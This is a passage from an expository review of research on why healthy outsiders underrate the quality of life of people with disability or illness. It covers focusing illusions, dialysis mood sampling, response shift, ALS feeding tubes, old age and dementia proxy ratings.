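Schkade and Kahneman examined the second step, attending to what would change, in a study unrelated to illness. They asked 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California to rate satisfaction with life overall and with eleven aspects of it, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). Some students rated their own lives. Others rated the life of a student who shared their values and interests at one of the other universities. The figures below show how far the ratings favoured California, after adjustment for differences between the student bodies, such as ethnicity.

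| Aspect of life | Students rating their own lives | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The Californian students liked their winters much better, as both groups expected, rating them four points higher on an eleven-point scale. Both groups also expected this to make the Californians more satisfied with their lives, but it did not.

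Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, which means overrating the importance of whatever one has been asked to think about. A student in Ohio deciding how satisfied she is with her life thinks about her friends, her degree and her money. When she thinks about a student in Los Angeles, the obvious difference is the sunshine, so she gives it too much weight. Midwestern students still disliked their winters but weren't thinking about them when they judged their lives, so the illusion doesn't require anyone to get used to the cold.

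Two further results support this reading. Students rated climate as more important to someone in the other region (3.28 on a five-point scale) than to someone in their own (3.06). When Schkade and Kahneman held expected satisfaction with winter weather constant, the expected Californian advantage in overall satisfaction disappeared. The same happened with cultural opportunities, but not with job prospects or social life. The difference in importance is small, though, and Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that a generally favorable impression of California may also have raised several of the students' ratings. That impression can't fully explain the results, because the same students expected California to be less safe.

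In the same study, students rated their own satisfaction at 2.79 on average but predicted only 1.99 for a similar student elsewhere. This 0.80 gap is larger than the supposed advantage of living in California. If people expect almost anyone else to be less satisfied than they are, part of a low estimate of disabled people's lives may have nothing to do with disability. This tendency can't explain the emergency staff's answers, because they were imagining themselves with a disability.

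Schkade and Kahneman think that predictions about paraplegia go wrong in the same way. Once the paralysis is no longer new, a paralysed person often thinks about other things, such as food or gossip, while an outsider imagining her life thinks only of the paralysis. This seems right about outsiders, but paralysis is much harder to ignore than weather, because a person has to deal with it every time she gets out of bed or looks for a toilet. So the California study is good evidence that the illusion exists, but weaker evidence about how much of the disability paradox the illusion explains.

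### Moods on dialysis

The best-known test of whether outsiders neglect adaptation is *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005). The researchers measured how patients felt during the day, to avoid relying on memory or on overall ratings that patients might make more positive for their carers. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched by age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random moments, once in every 90 minutes of the day for most participants, and asked how the person had felt just before the beep, on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered about 39 times on average and controls about 43.

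At the end of the week, the participants estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood in various circumstances. The healthy people imagined having been on dialysis for at least a year, and the patients imagined never having had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
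| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their average mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38, but the measured difference between healthy people and patients was 0.13. The healthy people expected to feel bad on balance, while the patients felt good on balance. The description of dialysis they read doesn't explain the error, because the patients read it too and gave almost the same mood estimate for it as for their own typical week. The healthy people knew what dialysis involves but misjudged how they would feel after a year or more of it.

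The difference of 0.13 wasn't statistically significant, but with only 49 pairs the study can't show that dialysis patients are as happy as anyone else, though people often report that it does. The data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 0.3 points. A loss of 0.13 is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to the loss that remained after three years in Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates for severely disabled people, although the two measures differ. Even a loss of 0.3 points would be less than a third of what the healthy people expected.

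Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the happier ones may have volunteered. Riis and colleagues checked for this bias as well as they could. Patients who had declined filled in a short questionnaire about their usual mood, and their average was 0.74. Patients who dropped out after answering at least one beep averaged 0.69. Neither figure suggests a bias. However, the study excluded people with dementia and people who were blind or deaf, whose lives on dialysis may be harder.

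Riis and colleagues also found a smaller error in how healthy people remembered their own moods. Healthy people recalled the past week as 0.60 when they had reported 0.83 at the time, while the patients' recollections matched their reports exactly. If healthy people underrate their own moods, they probably underrate other people's too, which could account for up to about a fifth of the 1.08-point gap between what the healthy people imagined and what the patients reported. The rest seems to come mostly from neglecting adaptation, unless patients have come to mean something different by "pleasant", which the researchers thought unlikely but could not rule out.

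The patients made a similar mistake about being healthy. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged only 0.83. By the patients' own estimates, kidney disease had lowered their average mood by about 0.55 points, roughly half the drop the healthy people expected but about four times the measured difference. Many of the patients apparently didn't realise how far they had adapted over years of dialysis.

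### People who have had the condition

If healthy people misjudge a condition only out of ignorance, as Koch thought, people who have lived with it and recovered should agree with those who still have it.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, tested this with colostomy patients, whose bowel had been diverted through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. They surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. All of them answered time trade-off questions about life with a colostomy. Although the former patients had lived with a colostomy themselves, they valued that life much lower than current patients did and about as low as the public did.

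Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients mostly reconstruct the experience from a theory about how colostomies affect people, rather than remember it. This fits the dialysis results, in which healthy people misremembered their moods after a single week. But a colostomy that surgeons later reverse may have been a different experience, because it was closer to the operation and patients who could wait for it to end had less reason to adapt. Current patients may also be biased in favour of the condition they have. Or former patients may have been content at the time but very glad of what they got back, like Peter Ubel with his piano, in which case they aren't misremembering anything. Researchers would need to have measured their moods before the reversal to find out.

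The simple version of the ignorance theory, that outsiders misjudge a condition because they don't know what it is like, looks wrong. People also need to know how much of their happiness or unhappiness was due to the condition, and living through it once doesn't reliably teach them that.

Knowing a disabled person helps somewhat. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that they are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good. However, people with a more positive view of disability may find it easier to make friends with disabled people, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers also didn't measure the moods of any paraplegics, so they couldn't tell which group was closer to the truth,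 although other studies of spinal injury suggest it was the second.

In a British experiment, *What Would It Be Like for Me and for You?*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 80 people with a chronic condition and 80 without one to predict how various conditions would affect their own happiness and other people's. Those with a condition predicted more accurately, even for conditions they didn't have, which suggests that living with one illness helps people understand life with another. But they still overestimated how unhappy others would be, and they tended to think they were happier than other people with the same condition. They also preferred their own condition to other conditions, which supports the suspicion that current patients are partial to what they have. They knew that healthy people misjudged them, but underestimated by how much.

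Knowing the person doesn't seem to prevent this misjudgment either. Three studies in Pollmann and Finkenauer's *Empathic forecasting* found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect the feelings of friends as well as strangers. The studies covered emotional events in general rather than disabilities, but the result fits the finding that rehabilitation staff overestimated how depressed their own patients were.

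### Attempts to correct the estimates

If outsiders focus too much on what a condition takes away, prompting them to think about the rest of life should lead them to rate life with it more highly. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, using three experiments and ten versions of a questionnaire. Members of the public rated life with paraplegia, partial blindness or a below-knee amputation, and the researchers checked whether ratings were higher after people considered how the condition would affect many areas of life.

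Ratings were significantly higher after the exercise in only one of the ten versions, and that increase was small and could easily have been luck. Ubel and colleagues concluded that they could not establish that a focusing illusion contributes significantly to the gap between patients and the public. Working independently, Walsh and Ayton also had some participants do a defocusing exercise before making predictions, and it had no effect.

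The same approach has worked with college football fans. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2000) found that fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first considered what else was likely to occupy them afterwards made better predictions, though they still exaggerated the effect. A football result doesn't change a student's classes or meals, so listing them shows her how little will be different. But paraplegia affects most areas of life at least a little, so asking people to consider its effect on each one may give them more losses to think about.

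Two teams have looked for the focusing illusion where it was supposed to explain the disability paradox, and they found almost no evidence of it. This is a problem for the focusing explanation but doesn't refute it, because an exercise meant to remove the illusion may fail either because the illusion is absent or because the exercise is a bad way to remove it. Neglect of adaptation has better direct support.

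Asking people to think about adaptation has been more successful. In experiments from 2005, Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson asked people to think about an upsetting experience and how their feelings about it had changed over time. Afterwards people expected a better quality of life with paraplegia. The approach makes sense, because people seem to know in retrospect that most changes matter less than they feared. Loewenstein and Shane Frederick had earlier asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group how matched changes had affected it over the last one. The first group expected much larger effects than the second remembered.

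There are two reasons to be cautious about the adaptation exercise. Someone who has just thought about getting over a bad experience can probably guess what answer the researchers want. Higher ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate. Thinking about adaptation presumably raises ratings for Huntington's disease as well as for a stable spinal injury, even though people adapt much less well to Huntington's.

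A more direct remedy is to tell people what patients report. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) found that people predicted their own feelings better when they relied on the reports of someone who had already been through the event. But to get this result, the researchers withheld all information about the event itself. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, object that people rarely have so little information in real life. A man deciding whether to start dialysis will hear that most patients feel fine, but he will also know about the needles, the diet and the three sessions a week. He can still set the reports aside in favour of what he imagines. Pollmann and Finkenauer likewise found that people still exaggerated the effect of events on others when they had other information.

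People's predictions of their own feelings are still partly accurate. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between how people expected to feel and how they later felt. People who expect an event to upset them more than it upsets others are often right, even if they overestimate how upset they will be.

### Fear and stigma

Outsiders who forget that people adapt make an honest mistake about how patients feel. Some low estimates of patients' quality of life probably come from fear or distaste instead, and better information about patients' moods won't correct those estimates.

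Colostomies are an obvious case, because many people find the idea disgusting. In a survey of patients and non-patients, non-patients who were more sensitive to disgust wanted less contact with colostomy patients, though the correlation was only 0.22, explaining about 5% of the variation. Patients who were more sensitive to disgust felt more stigmatised, and feeling stigmatised was strongly related to lower life satisfaction. So disgust may lead outsiders to expect worse lives, and may also make patients' lives worse. Where it does make them worse, pessimistic outsiders are partly right.

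This evidence is indirect, because people can want to avoid someone without thinking her life is bad. But avoidance could easily lower people's estimates of disabled lives over time. People who keep away from disabled people never find out how they live, and it was the students who had never known a paraplegic who expected paraplegics to be mostly in bad moods. None of the researchers followed people to see whether disgust led to avoidance and then to low estimates, so this remains a guess.

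Walsh and Ayton found that healthy people predicted they would be less happy with a condition than other people who had it. A mistaken belief about the condition would lower both predictions equally, so it can't explain the difference, which looks more like fear. The participants apparently thought that others would cope better than they would. If the emergency staff who imagined their own spinal injuries were like these participants, they would have given a higher figure for their patients, and the 17% exaggerates how badly they thought of their patients' lives.

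People may also dread an illness for reasons unrelated to mood. Riis and colleagues mention that people value meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with how pleasant their days are.

Outsiders don't underrate every illness, so their misjudgments can't come simply from thinking the worst of illness. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected outsiders to give higher ratings than patients do to conditions with no clear outward sign. They found this for pain, which people in pain gave lower utility ratings than people without pain did. Outsiders can see a wheelchair or a colostomy bag and give it too much weight, but they can't see pain, and someone who feels well has trouble imagining it. Telling outsiders to rate all illness more generously would make their estimates for people in pain even less accurate.

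## Whether reports of a good life can be taken at face value

Healthy people who expect life on dialysis to be miserable are wrong only if patients who call it pleasant mean what they appear to mean. Part of the gap between the two views may come from how disabled people answer survey questions. A woman with severe arthritis might rate her life 7 out of 10, though she would have called the same life a 5 before she fell ill. She might be comparing herself with sicker people, or hiding her unhappiness from the interviewer to avoid pity. Surveys may also miss patients who would have answered 3, because they have died or are too ill to respond.

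### Response shift

A response shift is a change in what a person's answer means. The review *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues evaluated a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, yet said in interviews that it had helped them. Howard's team suspected that the course had changed the participants' standard for calling themselves dogmatic. They proposed asking people at the end of a study to rate again how they were at the start, a method called the then-test. If the new rating differs from the original one, the standard has probably changed.

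Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz brought the idea of response shift into research on quality of life. Their 1999 definition has three components. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards, reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life matters to her, and reconceptualisation is a change in what she thinks quality of life consists of.

Suppose a woman named Anna scores three parts of her life out of 10, and her overall rating is the average, weighted by how much each part matters to her. Being active counts for 50%, work for 30%, and family and friends for 20%. She then develops a lung disease that leaves her breathless after one flight of stairs. Her work stays the same, and she sees more of her family.

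| Anna's ratings | Being active | Work | Family and friends | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7.8 |
| After, judged as before | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5.2 |
| After, with recalibration | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.2 |
| After, with reprioritisation | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 |
| After, with reconceptualisation | – | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |

If Anna recalibrates, she compares herself with other lung patients and calls 5 what she used to call 3. If she reprioritises, family and friends count for 50% of her rating and physical activity for 20%. If she reconceptualises, she stops counting physical activity and gives its 50% to quiet mornings in the garden, which she had never thought to include and now scores at 8. She then rates her life almost as highly as she did before she was ill.

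Recalibration raises Anna's rating by a point even though neither her life nor her feelings about it have improved. If her priorities have changed, however, she may really be happier because she minds less about what she can't do. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, complain that the definition of response shift covers both cases, so finding a response shift doesn't show whether a patient has adapted or has only changed how she uses the rating scale. Some philosophers distrust preferences that a loss has reshaped, but they are questioning what is good for Anna, who could still be reporting her feelings accurately.

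### Tests of scale recalibration

To find out whom people compare themselves with, Peter Ubel and others varied the wording of a question about health in *What is perfect health to an 85-year-old?* (2005). They asked 1,015 Americans, all in their mid-fifties or older, to rate their current health from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). A random third saw only "perfect health", another third saw "perfect health for someone your age", and the rest saw "perfect health for a 20-year-old". The first two groups averaged 73 and the last averaged 66. Most people apparently take "perfect health" to mean something close to perfect health for their age, which raises their ratings by about seven points compared with the 20-year-old standard.

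*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* treats this experiment as an example of a general problem. Respondents have to decide for themselves which lives belong at the top and bottom of the scale. They might consider every life open to a human being, including LeBron James's, or only the lives that are realistic for them. If disabled people consider only realistic lives, they could give high scores to lives they would gladly exchange. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview studies, lists ten in which researchers saw signs of this kind of recalibration. Patients often compared themselves with people in poorer health, real or imagined, and many lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

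People can also recalibrate their ratings without comparing themselves with anyone. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats a US National Research Council example of a person who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same chronic pain at 5.

The seven-point difference shows that recalibration happens, but nobody in Ubel's experiment estimated anyone else's life, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between patients and outsiders is due to recalibration. Lacey and her colleagues, who included Ubel, designed their 2008 study to find out. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life that goes with 25 conditions, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). The conditions ranged from dandruff to quadriplegia and included non-medical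 troubles such as a bad marriage. The researchers compared the groups' ratings and how each group ranked the conditions.

Lacey and colleagues concluded that recalibration, in which patients only use higher numbers than other people, can't account for the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings. Recalibration should also raise patients' ratings of other conditions, such as dandruff and bad marriages, and leave their own disease in the same place in the order. But people with lung disease, people with diabetes and healthy people gave the same average rating across all the conditions and used the same range of the scale. Patients rated and ranked their own disease higher than healthy people did, but neither patient group rated the other's disease any higher than healthy people did. In their data, changing from ratings to rankings closed none of the gap.

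This is good evidence against a general habit of using higher numbers, but it applies to less of the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings than it seems to. The lung condition in the study made a person short of breath after two blocks of brisk walking or one flight of stairs. Healthy people rated it 54.4, while lung patients rated their own lives 73.0. Patients who said their lungs were about as bad as the description rated their lives nearly the same, at 72.3. But the reported significance test implies that lung patients rated the described condition only about three points higher than healthy people did. Most of the 19-point gap is therefore between how patients rated a described lung condition and how they rated their own lives, which they never ranked against the other conditions. The ranking test would miss a patient who applies ordinary standards to a condition like dandruff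 but more lenient ones to her own life.

A simpler explanation for those points is that rating a condition differs from rating a life. Participants gave an average of 58.5 to being thirty pounds overweight and 64.7 to a long, unpleasant commute. Yet the healthy participants rated their own lives at 82.7, and some of them were surely overweight or commuting. A trouble probably looks worse on a list than as one part of somebody's week. This may be the focusing illusion, or people may think the question is about how bad the trouble is. In the second case they haven't misjudged anyone's life, and part of the measured gap comes from comparing answers to two different questions.

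The results also depend on the condition and on how researchers present it. *Compared to what?* (Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel, 2011) used a similar method with 1,865 people and found recalibration in ratings of obesity but not of diabetes. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) compared lung patients with prospective jurors in Philadelphia. Among people who saw only one description, patients rated mild lung disease 15 points higher than the jurors did, but severe lung disease less than three points higher. If patients had simply used higher numbers for everything, they would have raised both ratings. When people saw five descriptions together, the difference between mild and severe grew from 16 to 45 points among the jurors and from 29 to 67 among the patients. Those changes are larger than many of the gaps that researchers want to explain.

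Recalibration can also make patients' scores too low. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, followed 44 Dutch people with recent spinal-cord injuries. On a line from death (0) to perfect health (1), the patients placed themselves at 0.67 shortly before they left the rehabilitation centre and at 0.65 some months after they had gone home. Looking back from home, however, they placed their health before discharge at 0.59. By their new standard they had improved by 0.06, and a stricter use of the line had hidden it. (Or they remembered the centre as worse than it was, which is the usual weakness of the then-test.)

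Their time trade-off answers rose from 0.62 to 0.69 over the same months, and they recalled their starting value almost exactly, as 0.61. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout had expected the time trade-off to resist recalibration, because a year is the same length for everyone. The group was small and individual answers were noisy, so the result is only modest support for this. But if the time trade-off does resist recalibration, then recalibration can't explain why colostomy patients gave higher values on it than the public did, since a patient who has only changed what she means by 7 out of 10 has no reason to give up fewer years.

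Outsiders' ratings depend on the scale too. In *Visual analogue scales*, people with dementia rated themselves, and proxies rated them, on three versions of a rating scale. From the first version to the third, the patients' average self-rating fell from 73.3 to 59.9, while the proxies' ratings of them fell from 67.2 to 39.4. The gap therefore widened from 6 points to about 20. It should have narrowed if the main cause had been patients rating themselves generously.

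*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi et al., 2023) reviewed 150 studies that followed patients over time. It found response shift in 130 of the studies but in only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested. Recalibration was typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in patients' priorities or in their idea of quality of life rarely exceeded 0.15.

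A recalibration of that size is small compared with most gaps between patients and outsiders, but large compared with the recovery that panel studies find. Oswald and Powdthavee estimate that severely disabled people regained about 0.19 points of life satisfaction in three years, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Typical recalibration could produce that entire gain without anyone feeling better. If people's standards became stricter, as they seem to have after spinal injury, recalibration could instead hide a larger recovery.

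### People with ALS and feeding tubes

Researchers can look for changes in patients' priorities by asking them to name the five areas of life that matter most to them, divide 100 points among the five, and repeat the exercise later. The method assumes that people judge their lives overall by weighing up the parts. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of ALS and feeding tubes, gives reasons to doubt this assumption.

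Jeannette Pols and Sarah Limburg interviewed 11 people with ALS in the Netherlands who had a feeding tube or were considering one, and drew on a colleague's interviews and observations of 28 others. Half of people with ALS die within three years of diagnosis. Early in the illness, the tube stood for everything these patients feared. One of them, Piet, recalled saying he wouldn't want to go on once he needed one. But he had never wanted to be in a wheelchair either, and now he asked his wife to push him so they could go out together.

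Another patient, Mr Jansen, refused the tube until he choked so badly in front of his family that they thought he was dying. Afterwards he agreed to it and even looked forward to it. Pols and Limburg don't think "response shift" describes this well, because his situation had changed along with his opinion. The tube would now stop him choking, whereas earlier it would have solved no problem he had. Their point is fair, since a researcher who saw only his questionnaires could easily mistake a sensible reaction to new facts for a change of standards.

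When the researchers asked about quality of life, patients looked for things they enjoyed or valued. Mrs Ralphs, who could no longer get out of bed, talked about the birthday party her three children had given her and said her mind was clear. Being bedridden did not make the party count for less in her answer. Pols and Limburg think a disability becomes a given, part of the setting in which good things may or may not happen.

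A healthy person who imagines being Mrs Ralphs thinks first of what she has lost. The two could agree about every hour of her day and still judge her life very differently. This may be the most interesting explanation of the disability paradox, since it doesn't require either person to be wrong about the facts.

But interviews with so few people can't show how most disabled people answer, and talking about one's life differs from choosing a number. If a survey had asked Mrs Ralphs for a score out of 10, she might have taken points off. Patients could make comparisons when they wanted to. James said that the feeding tube had made his daily life worse because he was stuck at home waiting for nurses to connect his feeding bags.

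If Pols and Limburg are even partly right, a 7 from someone with ALS and an 8 from a healthy person don't show that ALS lowers quality of life by one point, because the healthy person may be comparing her life with her friends' lives or with how it was last year. A low score is probably easier to interpret, because someone who looks for good things and still rates her life a 2 presumably finds few of them.

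Averaging people's reports can also hide how much they differ. Pols and Limburg imagine ten people who are happy with a feeding tube because it frees their time and five who are unhappy because it has only replaced one misery with another. The average would show a slight benefit, which describes none of the fifteen. Of the patients in their study, Harry thought it terrible to have plastic coming out of his stomach, while Jenita dismissed the question.

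### Warding off pity

Disabled people have a reason to sound cheerful, since admitting to unhappiness may confirm a listener's belief that disability makes life unhappy. Researchers could test for this by comparing anonymous answers with face-to-face ones, or by asking some people about their lives before mentioning their disability and others after.

Stroke survivors might have overstated how well they were doing in the interviews for *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, because two doctors and a physiotherapist asked the questions and a spouse or carer was present about a third of the time. Eight survivors with significant disability rated their health good or excellent, yet on an anxiety questionnaire two of them scored in the severe range and three in the moderate range. These five may have been sincere, since an anxious person can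 believe her health is good, but their ratings left out something important about how they were doing.

Pride doesn't explain the gap in more private settings. Lacey's lung and diabetes patients answered online, with no interviewer to impress. The dialysis patients reported their moods to a handheld computer all week, and it would be hard to keep up a brave face for that long. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, notes that people answer differently when they know that researchers are surveying them as patients, but he thinks such misreporting can't be the main explanation. Even if some disabled people exaggerate, he finds it highly implausible that someone who claims a good quality of life would really be better off dead. This seems right. A doctor who suspects bravado might reasonably wonder whether a patient's "excellent" means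 "fairly good", but would need much stronger evidence to conclude that it means "unbearable".

### People missing from the surveys

To find out how much the people missing from the data affect the results, researchers would have to follow everyone from the day of injury or diagnosis and keep the last answers of those who die or drop out, but few studies come close to doing this.

| Study | People approached or enrolled | People interviewed or analysed | Who was missing |
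|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal injury, Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout | 74 | 44 | 14 refused at the start; later losses included one death and two people in major pain |
| Stroke interviews | 45 | 28 | 17 declined; people with severe language or cognitive problems were ineligible |
| Feeding tubes in ALS, three months after placement | 27 | 14 | 5 had died and 8 had become too ill |

None of the 28 stroke survivors both had a significant disability and rated their own health as poor. Such people surely exist, so recruitment must have missed them.

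Missing participants could seriously bias an average. The spinal injury study kept 44 of the 74 people it approached (59%), and they rated their health at 0.65 on average after going home. If the other 30 would have averaged 0.35, the figure for all 74 would be about 0.53. Nobody knows the missing people's scores, though, and in the dialysis study those who refused reported much the same moods as those who took part.

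People missing from the surveys also matter more for some questions than for others. Someone who wants to know what life is like for people who have lived with paralysis for ten years can ignore those who died in the first month. Those deaths do matter to a newly injured man who asks what lies ahead, because he may also die early. People who can't answer surveys at all, such as some people with advanced dementia, are missing from nearly every figure.

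### How much of the gap these explanations can carry

A generous correction for recalibration would lower every patient's score by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, the typical size of the effect in Sawatzky and colleagues' review.

| Condition | Patients' own rating | Outsiders' estimate | Gap in standard deviations | Share of the gap recalibration could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, 0 to 100 | 73.0 | 54.4 | about 0.8 | 25–37% |
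| Diabetes, 0 to 100 | 78.5 | 63.6 | about 0.7 | 29–43% |
| Dialysis, mood from −2 to 2 | 0.70 | −0.38 | about 2 | 10–15% |

The true share is probably lower, because the ranking test showed no recalibration for lung disease or diabetes, and the people with spinal injuries had become stricter. Obesity may be an exception.

Some disabled people may say their lives are good to ward off pity, but this probably explains little of the gap between their ratings and outsiders' expectations, because the gap remains when people answer in private. There is too little evidence to estimate how much it explains. People missing from the samples probably also explain little of the gap for stable conditions. For example, an implausible number of people would have to be missing to account for the difference between how emergency staff and survivors judge life after a spinal injury. Missing people could explain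 much of the gap for ALS and other fast-progressing diseases, because a study can lose nearly half its sample in three months.

Changed priorities and the habit of naming good things are the hardest explanations to measure. They could account for much of the gap in studies like the lung-disease survey, where the difference between how patients rated a described condition and how they rated their own lives makes up about 15 of the 19 points. They explain much less of the dialysis gap, because both groups in that study judged how pleasant the days are. Outsiders' error is the best explanation for most of that gap. In studies where patients rated their own lives and outsiders rated a description of a disease, nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from outsiders' error.

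## Old age, dementia and people who can barely communicate

Most of the people in the studies so far had one main condition, such as paralysis or kidney failure, and could still fill in a questionnaire. Old age and dementia take away many abilities at once, and some brain injuries leave people able to answer only with eye movements. If outsiders underrate these lives too, their error extends beyond conditions like paralysis. But self-reports, the main evidence that outsiders are wrong, also become harder to collect and trust.

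### What people expect of old age

*Hope I Die Before I Get Old* (Lacey, Smith and Ubel, 2006) surveyed 273 Americans aged 21 to 40 and 269 aged 60 to 86. Participants rated their current happiness from 0 to 10, then estimated their own and the average person's happiness at 30 and at 70. The older group was happier by about a third of a standard deviation. Yet both groups thought the average 30-year-old was happier than the average 70-year-old, and the older group expected a slightly steeper decline.

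The younger participants expected other people's happiness to fall with age but not their own, and their predictions for themselves were more accurate. The older participants believed they had been happier at 30 than the young people in the study said they were. As with the former colostomy patients, having the experience themselves didn't make them less pessimistic about it.

A single survey can't rule out that the older participants really were happier at 30 than today's young adults are. Lacey and colleagues reply that studies following the same people over time find stable well-being through most of adulthood. Older people may also be rating themselves against others their age, as they do when rating their health. The researchers sensibly told participants in advance that they would rate several ages, but this probably only partly solved the problem.

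A German study, *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Human Wellbeing* (Schwandt, 2013), avoids most of these problems by matching 132,609 forecasts of life satisfaction to what the same people later reported. People overestimated their future life satisfaction by 9.8% at age 21 and underestimated it by 4.5% at 68, which is an error of about 0.3 points for someone whose life satisfaction turns out to be 7 out of 10. *Forecasting life satisfaction across adulthood* (2013), which used a German sample of more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 96, also found that expected life satisfaction differed with age, and by more than current life satisfaction, which showed few age differences.

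People can apparently be pessimistic about old age and still optimistic about their own next few years. According to Quartz's *How optimistic are you about the future?*, the economist Angus Deaton analysed answers from 1.7 million people in 166 countries and found that people consistently and wrongly predict they will be better off in five years. In Lacey's survey, people were likewise most pessimistic when they judged somebody else.

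### The last years of life

Well-being seems to fall near the end of life. Economists have found in more than 50 countries that it follows a U-shape over age, lowest in mid-life and rising afterwards. Schwandt adds that this pattern no longer holds in the years right before death. Lacey and colleagues mention small declines among the oldest old in studies that followed people over time, but give no figure.

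A small decline in the average for very old people could hide a large decline in those who are dying. Suppose one 85-year-old in five is within two years of death, and that these people's life satisfaction is two points lower. The average for all 85-year-olds then falls by only 0.4 points. If half of the dying are too ill to answer, the survey average falls by about 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why averages by age are a poor measure of how people fare in their final years. Researchers need to group answers by time before death instead.

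A decline in happiness in the last years of life would fit the evidence that people adapt poorly to progressive illness. But it would not make the estimates in Lacey's survey accurate, because participants were judging life at 70, when most people have many years left. If they pictured someone frail and close to death, they were not judging the life of a typical 70-year-old.

### Dementia as rated by two people

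In most of the studies described so far, outsiders imagined a condition or judged a stranger. In dementia research, a family carer such as a wife or son usually rates the patient's life on the same questionnaire the patient answers. The most common questionnaire, the QoL-AD (Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease), covers 13 areas of everyday life. Each is rated poor, fair, good or excellent, for one to four points, so totals range from 13 to 52. Carers rate the patient's situation as they themselves see it.

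*Differences in trajectories of quality of life according to type of dementia* (Martyr, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) used both versions with 1,555 people with dementia and 1,327 carers in Britain, some of them for up to six years. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* covers 1,330 people living at home or in nursing homes in several European countries. *Quality of Life Assessments in Individuals With Young-Onset Dementia and Their Caregivers* is much smaller and covers people whose dementia began unusually early.

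| Study | Patients' average | Carers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martyr and colleagues, less than a year after diagnosis | 36.5 | 34.0 | 2.5 |
| Martyr and colleagues, seven to eight years after diagnosis | 35.7 | 30.7 | 5.0 |
| *Inter-rater agreement*, Europe | 33.2 | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| *Quality of Life Assessments*, young-onset dementia | 35.7 | 29.0 | 6.7 |

A gap of 3.4 points means that the carer marks three or four of the 13 areas one grade lower than the patient does. On average, patients in Britain rated their lives just below "good", and carers rated those lives between "fair" and "good". The carers were pessimistic, but much less so than the emergency staff who imagined their own spinal injuries.

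The two sets of ratings also move apart over time. Martyr and colleagues estimate that patients' ratings fall by 0.15 points a year and carers' by 1.63, or about one point and nearly ten points over six years. The averages in the table diverge less, presumably because people who were declining fast dropped out of the study. The researchers' model corrects for this, but the correction assumes, among other things, that ratings change at a steady rate, so the ten-point figure is less certain than the direction of the change.

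Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives in explaining the difference*, pooled 96 studies of dementia. Carers giving their own view rated patients' quality of life 0.53 standard deviations lower than the patients did, but the gap was 0.25 when researchers asked carers to answer as the patient would. If the difference between these gaps is real, carers know that the patient would give a higher rating, but disagree with it.

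The comparison is imperfect because only two of the 96 studies used both kinds of instruction. More than half of the ratings that carers gave on the patient's behalf came from DEMQOL, a family of questionnaires and the only instrument on which carers rated patients' lives higher than the patients did. Including it is bound to shrink the pooled gap between carers' and patients' ratings. Still, on the three other measures that researchers had used with both instructions, the gap was also smaller when carers tried to answer as the patient would.

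### What predicts the disagreement

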